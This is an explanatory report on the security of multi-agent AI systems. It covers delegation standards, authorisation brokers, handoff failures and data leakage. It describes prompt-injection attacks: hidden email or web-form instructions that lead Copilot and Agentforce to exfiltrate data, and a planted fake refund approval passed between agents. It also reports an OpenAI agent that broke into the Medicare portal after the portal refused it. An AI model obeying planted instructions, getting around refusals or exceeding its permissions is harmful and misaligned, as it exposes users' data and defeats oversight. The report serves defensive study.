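Work on standards for agent identity is active but far from finished. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's rules rest, is still a draft, with a target of December 2026 for submission to the IETF's steering group. Most of the work specific to agents consists of Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit without the IETF's endorsement. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors come from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, among others, but no working group had adopted it by 16 August 2026, the cutoff date of Surapani and colleagues' survey of standards. It expires on 7 January 2027 unless its authors renew it. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues,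 2026), combines OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps.

A proposal called Transaction Tokens has more formal backing, as the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists it as an OAuth working group document. These tokens carry the identities of the user and the calling program along a chain of calls, but only within one trusted domain. They could serve the retailer's four agents, but not a payment agent that belongs to another company.

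There may be too many proposals for anyone to follow. At an OAuth working group meeting in June, one participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The count is approximate because the participant used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find and sort the drafts. The group's problem was how to choose among them.

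### A test of four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, published a gap analysis in August 2026 that starts from a harsh assumption. An attacker already controls everything that an agent's language model writes, and the test is whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text steers an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.
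- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its part of the task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements. Authority should be traceable to a person, become narrower at each handoff, stay bound to its holder and expire quickly. Keys should change automatically, revocation should reach the tools promptly, and tampering with the log should be detectable. The eighth, which they consider decisive, is that something other than the language model decides what is authorised, because otherwise an attacker who controls the model can approve anything.

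They first built their own system, in which all the agents share one broad token and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, as expected for a system with none of the eight safeguards. It is more useful to know whether the tools developers use have the same weakness by default.

| What they examined | How they examined it | Result with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent | Open to all four threats, meets none of the eight requirements |
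| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Same result |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Same result |
| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial protection against token theft, open to the other three, meets some requirements in part |

The first three are frameworks for building agents and are not presented as authorisation systems. Developers can add the missing checks, so the result applies to the frameworks without those additions. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic. LangGraph is the only system covered by both audits, and in both it did not check each call again by default.

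The MCP row depends more on judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi rate the same specification differently in two of their tables on key changes, revocation and logging, although they give it no credit in either table for narrowing authority at each handoff. They also rate the specification as written, and many servers don't follow it. They cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication and that all 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw.

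Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between the agents and the tools. At each handoff, it issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the last and works only for the agent that receives it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model and logs the chain of handoffs. Revoking a token also disables all tokens derived from it. The broker blocked the four attacks and 11 more aimed at its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

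In its 2,000 randomised scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 possible actions with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. The environment was synthetic, 8,100 is its size, and 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks that the simulation handed out. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the counts depend on this ratio and put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach no longer grows when the company adds tools and data. That finding follows from the design and would probably hold elsewhere. The size of the reduction would differ, because a company that already gives each agent a separate, limited login starts well below 8,100.

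The test also provides little evidence of how the broker would perform in a real product. The two researchers ran only one framework, LangGraph, and used no live language model. They have not yet built the broker into any of the frameworks or released its code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a security product they say follows the same principles. These limitations don't cast doubt on the gap in the frameworks, since anyone can inspect the defaults, but the broker's results need an independent test.

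### What a broker cannot stop

A broker limits an agent to the authority it received but cannot stop the agent from misusing that authority. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as an agent using authority it legitimately holds for a purpose that nobody intended. But the broker checks only the limits in the token, so it can block such an action only when the attacker's purpose falls outside them. If the Tokyo token allows any flight that day for up to $1,500, a compromised sub-agent can still buy the most expensive seat under the limit. A token for a $180 refund on one order will also let the payment agent refund a coffee machine that isn't broken. Tighter checks on the details of each call help with the flight, but the broker cannot tell from any token whether the machine is broken.

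The experiment also measured only compromised sub-agents. A compromised orchestrator keeps all the authority the user granted and can pass any part of it to a sub-agent with a valid token. In the refund system, narrow tokens for the three sub-agents give little protection if the intake agent, which is the most exposed to strangers, can request any refund.

Permitted actions can also combine to produce a result that nobody permitted. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and can infer relationships that no single source discloses. They rated ten families of security mechanism on whether they limit such combinations, and found that two do so partially and eight do not.

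### Who acted, and for whom

After a wrong payment, the company needs to know which agent caused it and who authorised that agent. Reid and colleagues call these problems causal and principal attribution, and treat them separately because a company can solve either one without the other.

Finding the agent responsible is difficult when each one logs only its own part. O'Reilly describes a compliance team that wants to know why a customer received a particular message. Four agents and two protocols were involved, and none of the logs contains the delegation. A full record of every action and handoff would solve much of this, but Reid and colleagues note that the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, and that there may be no such step if the harm came from many individually reasonable ones. In that case the whole group of agents is responsible, and the company has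 to decide in advance which person answers for it.

Attempts to find the person fail for more mundane reasons. Agents may share a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, so the log doesn't show which agent took an action. An agent may serve many people without recording whose task it was working on. Or the company may never have linked its agents to named owners. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards exist for closing these gaps, at least within one organisation, and recommend that each agent have its own identity, linked to an accountable owner.

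Many companies don't seem to have done this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They are cautious about whether the survey is representative. They consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable person more dangerous than a call with no credential, because the first looks legitimate.

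Signed tokens can preserve the chain of delegation as evidence, but a signature proves only that whoever held a key delegated something, not that the person intended a particular payment made several handoffs later. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that link the user's intent to the delegation, authorisation and execution, since existing audit systems often capture isolated events. Such records also create a risk, because a log that contains full tasks and retrieved customer data is an attractive target for thieves.

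Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator are even harder to account for. If someone terminates the orchestrator and the stop signal doesn't reach its sub-agents, they keep running with their permissions, possibly with nobody watching. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass its stop signal on to every sub-agent, that agents have a maximum lifespan, and that the platform cap how many can run at once and the resources they can use. The maximum lifespan matters most when the orchestrator crashes, because it may never send the signal.

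## How a request nobody approved reaches an agent that can carry it out

The payment agent in the refund system acts on messages from other agents, so it may pay out money that nobody approved if the request looks like the usual ones. An outsider can plant such a request in text that an agent reads. It can also happen without an attacker, when an agent makes a mistake that the others build on or passes on a genuine request without the limits that came with it.

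### Planted instructions

Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a customer could add a line to her complaint claiming that a manager has approved an $1,800 refund. The intake agent has to read the complaint to do its job, and it may pass the claim on as part of the task.

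The retailer can't make the intake agent ignore requests in customers' messages, because it wants customers to send requests. Siu and colleagues therefore define this kind of attack by two conditions: the agent follows an instruction from a source that has no authority to give it, and the resulting action doesn't serve what the user asked for. In their example, an instruction to delete a particular file is routine when it comes from the user and destructive when the same words come from a stranger, so a filter that checks only the wording will get one of the two cases wrong.

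Where the text appears also matters. According to *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, when it was in a software project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. Documentation often contains genuine instructions, which may explain the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the same holds for messages. If it does, a handoff makes a planted request more effective, because it moves the text from a stranger's email into a colleague's task description.

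A handoff also removes the evidence of where a request came from. In the invoice case from the previous section, the finance sub-agent became a confused deputy. It saw only the orchestrator's request, not the email, so it was less able than the orchestrator to notice that the request came from a stranger.

The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the agents because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains, the first compromised agent passes the instruction on in its ordinary messages. The survey describes an experiment in which a single manipulated image, given to one agent, overrode the safeguards of more than a million others as they relayed it. Few companies connect nearly that many agents, but the attack took no more effort than compromising one.

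### Why the next agent obeys

The agent that receives the request could still refuse it. Reid and colleagues say one reason it often doesn't is that developers train most language models to deal with a single user and to be agreeable to that user. A message from another agent arrives where the user's instruction would normally be, and the model treats it as one. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) calls this "implicit trust".

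Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 language models would install malicious software on a test machine. They delivered the command in a user's prompt, in a document the agent looked up to answer a harmless question, or through another agent that had read such a document but could not run the command itself.

| Where the command came from | Models that ran it at least once, out of 18 |
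|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 |
| A document the agent looked up | 15 |
| Another agent | 18 |

Each model faced up to 18 attempts in each setting, and one successful attack counted as a failure, so the last row doesn't mean that agents always obey one another. Fifteen models also failed in both other settings. The evidence that models obey agents more readily than documents therefore comes from the remaining three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. They refused the command in the document but ran it when another agent requested it.

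The set-up also made the second agent likely to obey. Its only job was to carry out the instructions it received, and its general instructions mentioned security only in passing. Still, a developer could easily describe a payment agent's job in the same way.

Those models date from July 2025 or earlier. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models, nearly all newer, without malicious software. A person asked one agent for information, and that agent forwarded the question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records, only some of which the person was entitled to see. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached the person anyway. The specialist had a way to check what the person was allowed to see but never used it for that purpose.

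The first agent provided little protection either, as it forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. Every model leaked in at least one run, at rates from 11% to 100%, though each model had only nine runs. The specialist did withhold some information. In 30 runs with personnel records, salaries never reached the person, but performance ratings did in 21. The models probably recognise a salary as private without further context, but whether this person may see a rating depends on permissions that nobody passed on.

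Ma and colleagues then changed the system so that it passed the person's permissions to the specialist along with the question. In 20 new runs, the specialist disclosed nothing it shouldn't have and still answered every time. They tested this with only one model, but the result suggests that the specialist would have respected the limit earlier if it had received it.

*Agents of Chaos* reports similar behaviour without a second agent in between. Its agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and one of them handed over a list of 124 email records. The agents refused only openly suspicious requests, such as one for an agent's configuration files, and a request for a slightly excessive refund would not look suspicious.

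Orchestrators also accept bad advice from their sub-agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), orchestrators consulted up to four sub-agents, at least one of which gave an unsafe answer. Consulting all four cut the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe answers from 63.8% to 33.5%. But when one sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The additional sub-agents often supported the dangerous recommendation, which limited the benefit of consulting them.

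### Mistakes that later agents treat as fact

The payment agent can send the wrong amount even without an attacker if the records agent misreads the price of the coffee machine. The payment agent receives $1,800 as the amount due and has no reason to look up the order, because another agent has just done so.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a line of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent copied figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned them into prose, and the fourth reviewed the text. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves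 the report because it is consistent.

The mistake becomes harder to find at each step. GPT-4o, which had to spot suspicious claims without seeing the filings, caught 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the finished report. Someone can look up a wrong number, but the finished report explains why costs rose, and the reader would have to work back from that explanation to the figure.

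Singh and Pawar then compared places to put an automatic check of the figures:

- With no check, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the end.
- With a check on the finished report, 58.4% survived.
- With the same check after each agent's work, 16.2% survived.

The comparison exaggerates the weakness of a final check because no agent was left to correct the errors it detected. A company could hold back a report or payment that failed the check. The early checks also had correct figures to compare against, which a company may not have. But the finding about timing is useful. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all the checks together caught 76.9%. In the refund system, the best time to compare the amount with the order would be right after the records agent reports it.

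The checks lowered the reports' quality rating from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

A bad plan can do more damage than a wrong figure because every later agent works from it. Barrak's *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) examined systems in which one agent plans, a second carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. Most of the failures the systems couldn't recover from began with a flawed plan. According to Reid and colleagues, the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. As the planner, GPT-4o made a mistake in 11% of cases on one set of questions and in 40% on the hardest set. Newer models would probably plan better, but the critic would still start from the plan it was given.

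Agents can create the evidence for one another's mistakes. Reid and colleagues report that in the AI Village experiment, each agent that came across the empty file took its existence as proof that the invented contact list was real.

### How common miscoordination is

Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, where agents don't correctly track or respond to what other agents know, intend or are responsible for. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the study sorted failures into 14 types, using 1,642 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks.

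*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the group's share as 32.3%. Agents drifted from the task in 7.4% of failures, went ahead without asking about something unclear in 6.8%, and withheld information in 0.8%. These appear to be the original study's figures, so they don't count as a replication.

Ma and colleagues gave 100 records from the same collection to an auditing agent that couldn't see the original labels. It reported 29 problems, with at least one in each of the seven frameworks. Later agents repeatedly treated an earlier agent's error or doubt as an established fact or a completed step. The audit supports the original reading of the records, but it re-examined old data, so it provides no evidence about new systems.

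The one-in-three figure describes why systems failed at their tasks, not how often they acted without permission, so a retailer can't use it to estimate how many of its refunds will be unauthorised. It does suggest that failed handoffs are ordinary.

### Requests that lose their limits

In another test by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean towards an 18% discount for a customer. The pricing committee has not approved it. An agent's summary leaves out this qualification, the sales database then lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved, although nobody lied and each change was small.

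The email gave the wrong status for the discount in 38 of 150 runs, or 25.3%. Later steps caught the error before it reached the customer in 60 of the 96 cases where a handoff introduced incorrect information. The remaining customers would have received a written promise that nobody at the company had authority to make.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for limits that lose their force on the way to an action. Such a limit may still appear in a summary or the final explanation, but it no longer governs what the agent does. To keep governing the action, the limit must be available when the agent acts and attached to the authority for that action. It must also be possible to check the action against the limit and to reconstruct the limit afterwards.

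Sun and colleagues show how a limit can stop working even while it remains visible. In one of their examples, the handoff note lists security approval as missing but describes it as a formality to complete later, and the next agent asks to send the document.

In their tests, when the note left the approval to somebody else, the limit lost its force in 76.7% of runs and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. When the note had been summarised repeatedly, the limit lost its force in 97.2% of runs, but the next agent took the forbidden action in only 31.9%. A note that gives the agent a reason to go ahead therefore seems more dangerous than one that drops details.

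Clearer instructions from the user may not solve this. The user stated the limit explicitly in every task that Xu and colleagues tested. When GPT-5.6 Sol led the work, 92% of the losses happened at the first handoff, where Sol restated the task before any other agent saw it.

The last agent then has a nearly finished task and a tool that can finish it. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that Sol tends to treat an action as permitted unless something clearly forbids it. A sub-agent that behaves this way would treat a missing limit as permission to finish the task.

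### Free text or a form

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney next week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent.

If the chatbot passes on the request as free text, it repeats the request accurately but doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot uses a form instead, the airport and class fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and tells the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor.

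A form makes omissions visible, and a program can check for them. In the refund system, the program could reject a message that lacks an order number or an amount. Fixed fields also leave less room for a planted sentence to travel with the task, and they make it easier to log what one agent passed to another.

Tests by Sun and colleagues show that the choice of fields matters. Their handoff notes already contained some status fields but still lost limits. The researchers added four pieces of information to 64 damaged notes: that the agent must stop, what approval is missing, who can give it, and what to do in the meantime. The next agent took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs before the repair and in none afterwards. In a separate comparison, a stop label alone reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, while naming the missing approval without a stop label left it at 73.4%. A company that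 can add only one field should therefore add one that states whether the action may go ahead.

However, Sun and colleagues filled in these fields themselves, with correct information. In a working system, an agent would usually have to fill them in, and a form accepts false values as well as true ones. If the chatbot guesses that the contractor is leaving from head office, the airport field is no longer empty and the booking agent has no reason to stop. The amount field would also accept a refund of $1,800 instead of $180, whether the wrong number came from an attacker or a misread order.

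The discount test suggests that a form can even add errors. The agents' first summary of the deal gave the wrong decision status in 3 of 146 cases, but the next record, in the sales database, was wrong in 43 of 150. The error most often began in the database's status field. This may be because a status field offers a few fixed choices, none of which describes a manager who is leaning towards yes. After Ma and colleagues repaired this workflow, the email still misstated the discount in 3 of 20 new runs, whereas their repairs to four other workflows left no failures of the kind they targeted.

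A form can also be complete without showing that anyone approved the request. The booking form has fields for the airport, destination, date and class, but none for who approved the fare. If the contractor asks for business class, the completed form goes through even if company policy allows contractors only economy. Adding an "approved by" field helps only if the booking agent can check the approval outside the form, since any agent that can write to the field can enter a manager's name.

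Forms can also fail because the model fills them in incorrectly. In *MASLab* (2025), a multi-agent system running on a small model often produced answers in the wrong format, and these accounted for more than half of its errors on two of three test sets. Larger and newer models probably do better, and a payment that fails because of a badly completed form is usually cheaper than one that goes to the wrong person. Still, a company needs a rule for handling invalid forms, because if the system falls back to free text to keep working, it loses the form's protection when something has already gone wrong.

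## Agents that handle customer data

To refund a customer for a broken coffee machine, the payment agent needs only an amount and a payment reference. The records agent can read much more, including the customer's address, past orders and notes from support staff, such as "off work after surgery, call in the afternoon". If it passes the whole record to the payment agent, the refund still arrives on time and no data is lost, so a retailer that checks only for failed tasks or missing data won't notice that the records agent shared more than it needed to.

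### The path of one record

The record can reach someone new at five points. The table assumes the retailer has added no checks of its own between the agents.

| Step | Who can see the record | What checks this |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The records agent | The database checks the agent's login |
| Working context | The model, while it writes for whoever it is serving | Usually only the model's own judgement |
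| Handoff | The payment and notification agents | Usually nothing |
| Output | Everyone who can read the email, ticket or chat channel | Sometimes a filter that looks for sensitive data |
| Memory | Any agent that later reads the same store | Access rules on the store, if the retailer has set any |

The working context is the text given to the model: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Once that text includes the notes field, the field can appear in anything the model writes. The model may well leave it out, but no program ensures that it does. Memory prolongs the problem, because a note that an agent saves today may enter the working context of another customer's task next month.

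*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reviewed five frameworks for building agents and found that they largely lacked protection for messages between agents. In AutoGPT, one of the five, any step of a task can read anything in memory. Commercial filters for personal data inspect what goes to the user but not what the agents send one another.

### Who reads the answer

Okta, which sells identity software, describes a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a Slack channel and the agent uses her login. When a junior analyst asks there about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves budget sheets and executive salary schedules that the CFO is allowed to open, and posts its answer to the channel. Okta points out that everyone in the channel now knows the chief executive's salary, even though the permission check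 worked correctly.

So far the agent is an ordinary confused deputy, and checking the analyst's permissions would have stopped it. But if the CFO asks the question herself, any check on the person asking will pass because she is entitled to the answer, and the rest of the channel will still read it. Retrieval checks miss this leak because they don't control who reads what the agent writes about a file after an authorized person requests it.

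Okta proposes that the system identify the readers first and then fetch only what all of them may see:

**data the agent may fetch = what reader 1 may see ∩ what reader 2 may see ∩ … ∩ what reader n may see**

The salary schedules would then never enter the working context, so the model could not reveal them. Okta sells software that does this calculation, but the method has drawbacks. Adding one member with few permissions reduces what the agent can tell everyone, so the CFO would have to ask in private. The system also needs a complete list of readers, which it lacks when someone forwards an email. And much private information has no permission setting of its own. Every support worker at the retailer may open the record that mentions the customer's surgery, but the surgery is still not a suitable topic for a group chat.

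### One agent, many customers

Context leakage occurs when data that a system handles for one person appears in its work for another. Reid and colleagues trace it partly to the same single-user training that makes agents obey one another, because models trained this way have no reliable way to track whose information is whose. Suppose the intake agent handles two complaints about coffee machines in the same context, and one customer asks which address the replacement will go to. Both addresses are in the context, and either could look like the right answer. The database cannot prevent the mix-up, because it released each address for a legitimate purpose.

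Reid and colleagues cite a leak rate of roughly 40% in meeting summaries, which comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote 20 meeting transcripts for the study. In each, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the fourth must not find out. That person then joins the meeting. The model being tested has to summarise the meeting for everyone who attended and include a public fact such as a deadline. Its prompt also explicitly tells it to respect privacy.

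GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its meeting summaries, and ChatGPT in 57%. When GPT-4 summarized each transcript ten times, the secret appeared at least once for 80% of the transcripts. Telling the models to work step by step didn't help. The 39% figure comes from one 2023 model on 20 invented meetings, with a single model writing each summary. Across the six models tested, the rate ranged from 9% to 57%, and the model with the lowest rate left the public fact out of 64% of its summaries.

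Newer models still have the problem. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of an employee's assistant in a work chat, with notes from the employee's earlier private conversations. A colleague then asked the assistant an ordinary question, for example about scheduling. The researchers compared a reply to the whole group with a reply that only one colleague would see, and in both cases told the model who should not receive the sensitive information.

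| Model | Leaks in a private reply | Leaks in a group reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models that Ruzzetti and colleagues tested leaked more in group replies than in private ones. The smaller open models, which companies can run on their own machines to keep data in-house, leaked the most. The researchers attribute the difference between group and private replies to the number of judgements involved. With five private facts and 20 colleagues, there are 100 pairs of fact and reader, and one wrong judgement is a leak. The conversations were synthetic and a language model decided what counted as a leak, so the rates may not carry over to a real office. The gap between private and group replies is probably more reliable, because both came from the same material.

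A company can avoid much of this by giving each customer and each task a separate working context, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They also describe a method in which agents handle placeholders instead of the real values. The notification agent would address its message to a placeholder, and an ordinary program would check that the agent may use the customer's email address before filling it in. This works for addresses and card references, which an agent only has to pass along, but not for the complaint itself, which the intake agent has to read.

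### What agents pass to one another

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to the agent that verified the details contained the patient's complete medical record. To measure how often this happens, they built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work and ran them on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical scenario contained 29 private fields, and the task required three of them. They counted any other private field that appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer as a leak.

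| Where the data appeared | Share of multi-agent runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

Single agents leaked data in 43.2% of their final answers, and dividing the work among several agents lowered that rate. But checking only final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7% of multi-agent runs, about six in ten of the runs that had one.

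These rates are weak evidence of harm. Half of the scenarios included an attack, the models are now old, and a diagnosis passed between agents inside a hospital may never reach a person who shouldn't see it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend the strict standard by pointing to privacy laws that limit internal sharing to what a task needs. They also note that extra copies give an intruder more places to look.

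In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) isolated the effect of how agents are arranged by running the same 485 scenarios with one model, Qwen3-32B, and varying only the number of agents and which could talk to which. They measured how often a protected value reached an agent that the larger arrangement had added. Without any attacker, this happened in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, in 44.1% when seven agents could all message one another, and in 49.9% when seven agents formed a hierarchy. Among agents of equal rank, the rate was almost the same with four, seven or ten of them. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the arrangement mostly changed where the data went.

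Ogundoyin and Ikram gave the added agents no permissions for the protected data, so every value that reached one counted as a leak. A real company would presumably give a new agent access to the fields its job requires, so its leak rate would be lower. Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents could together work out a value that neither had received. They found no confirmed case in 172,949 pairs, so the leaks in this test came from agents handing data over directly.

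One proposed remedy is a filter on messages between agents. It detects protected values, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes them if not. In the evaluation, 96.7% of unauthorised disclosures went through without the filter and 29.3% with it. Removing every sensitive value regardless of recipient did about as well, at 28.3%, but it let through only 20.5% of authorised disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the filter.

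Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% were values that the filter failed to detect. Agents tend to paraphrase information, and El Yagoubi and colleagues found that searching for known markers and formats, such as card numbers, caught only 18% of leaks. A handoff form with a few fixed fields may therefore protect data better than a filter on free text, because it has no field where an agent could mention the surgery.

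### Microsoft 365 Copilot: demonstrated

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot something, it may retrieve that email together with confidential documents, follow the instructions and put confidential data into a web address on the attacker's server. Requesting that address sends the data to the attacker. The user never has to open the email or click on anything.

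Copilot retrieved only data the user was entitled to see, but nothing checked whether that data should go to the attacker's server. Microsoft deployed a fix. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 published cases, classes the weakness as demonstrated but not realised, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Okta describes a similar weakness in Agentforce, the agent product of Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records. Noma Security found the weakness in September 2025 and showed that a stranger could hide instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent also carried out the hidden instructions. It could send the results to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted, although the domain's registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain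 for $5. This case is also a demonstration, and it resembles the refund system because the retailer's help page also lets strangers write text that an agent with access to customer records will read.

### Salesloft Drift: realised

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales, provided by Salesloft, that customers connect to other systems, including Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens for Drift to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts investigated the campaign, and the company reports that it began as early as 8 August, continued until at least 18 August, and involved the systematic export of large volumes of data. CyberScoop quotes one of the analysts, Austin Larsen, as saying that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That figure counts organisations that may have lost data, not confirmed thefts or the people in the records.

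The thieves took support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). They searched for access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Stolen customer data can therefore give thieves access to other systems. The theft had already spread beyond Salesforce, and Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised Drift's customers to treat the tokens for all its integrations as compromised.

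None of these accounts describes the chat agent doing anything wrong. It had long-lasting access to many companies' records, and its tokens evidently worked for the thieves too. Short token lifetimes alone would not have stopped them, since ThaiCERT says they also stole refresh tokens, which could have renewed their access. Binding the tokens to their holder would have stopped the thieves unless they had also taken the secret keys.

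### The Medicare statistics portal: realised

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the website where Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, publishes statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that it had first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then used the public reporting page to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

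This case counts as realised because the agent entered a real government system without permission, but the damage seems to have been small. The portal publishes aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the behaviour and to the delay. He said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which found a way around the refusals.

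Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
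| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after learning of it. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, so the government was responsible for part of the delay. Government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine this failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

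Neither of the real cases involved one agent passing customer data to another, which is what the tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues and by Ogundoyin and Ikram measured. Such leaks may do little harm in practice, but they would be hard to discover, because a company that doesn't inspect messages between its agents is unlikely to notice or report one. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the leaks are harmless.

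### After the data has left

A company can ask a bank to return a wrong payment and can restore deleted files from a backup, but neither remedy works for a disclosure, because someone else now has a copy of the data. Salesloft cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August 2025, according to Field Effect, a security company. By then the exports that Google describes had been running for up to 12 days, and cutting the connections could only prevent new ones. Customers also cannot change their medical history the way a company can disable and replace a stolen access key.

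Deleting data within the company is also harder than it looks. If the records agent has passed on the note about the surgery, deleting it from the customer database removes only the original. Copies may remain in the other agents' working contexts, in shared memory and in the logs.

The customers can do even less. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company deploys an agent, not only on the model. In some incidents where agents had little supervision, the harm reached people who had never used the agent. Someone whose support case was in a company's Salesforce account in August 2025 may never have heard of Drift.

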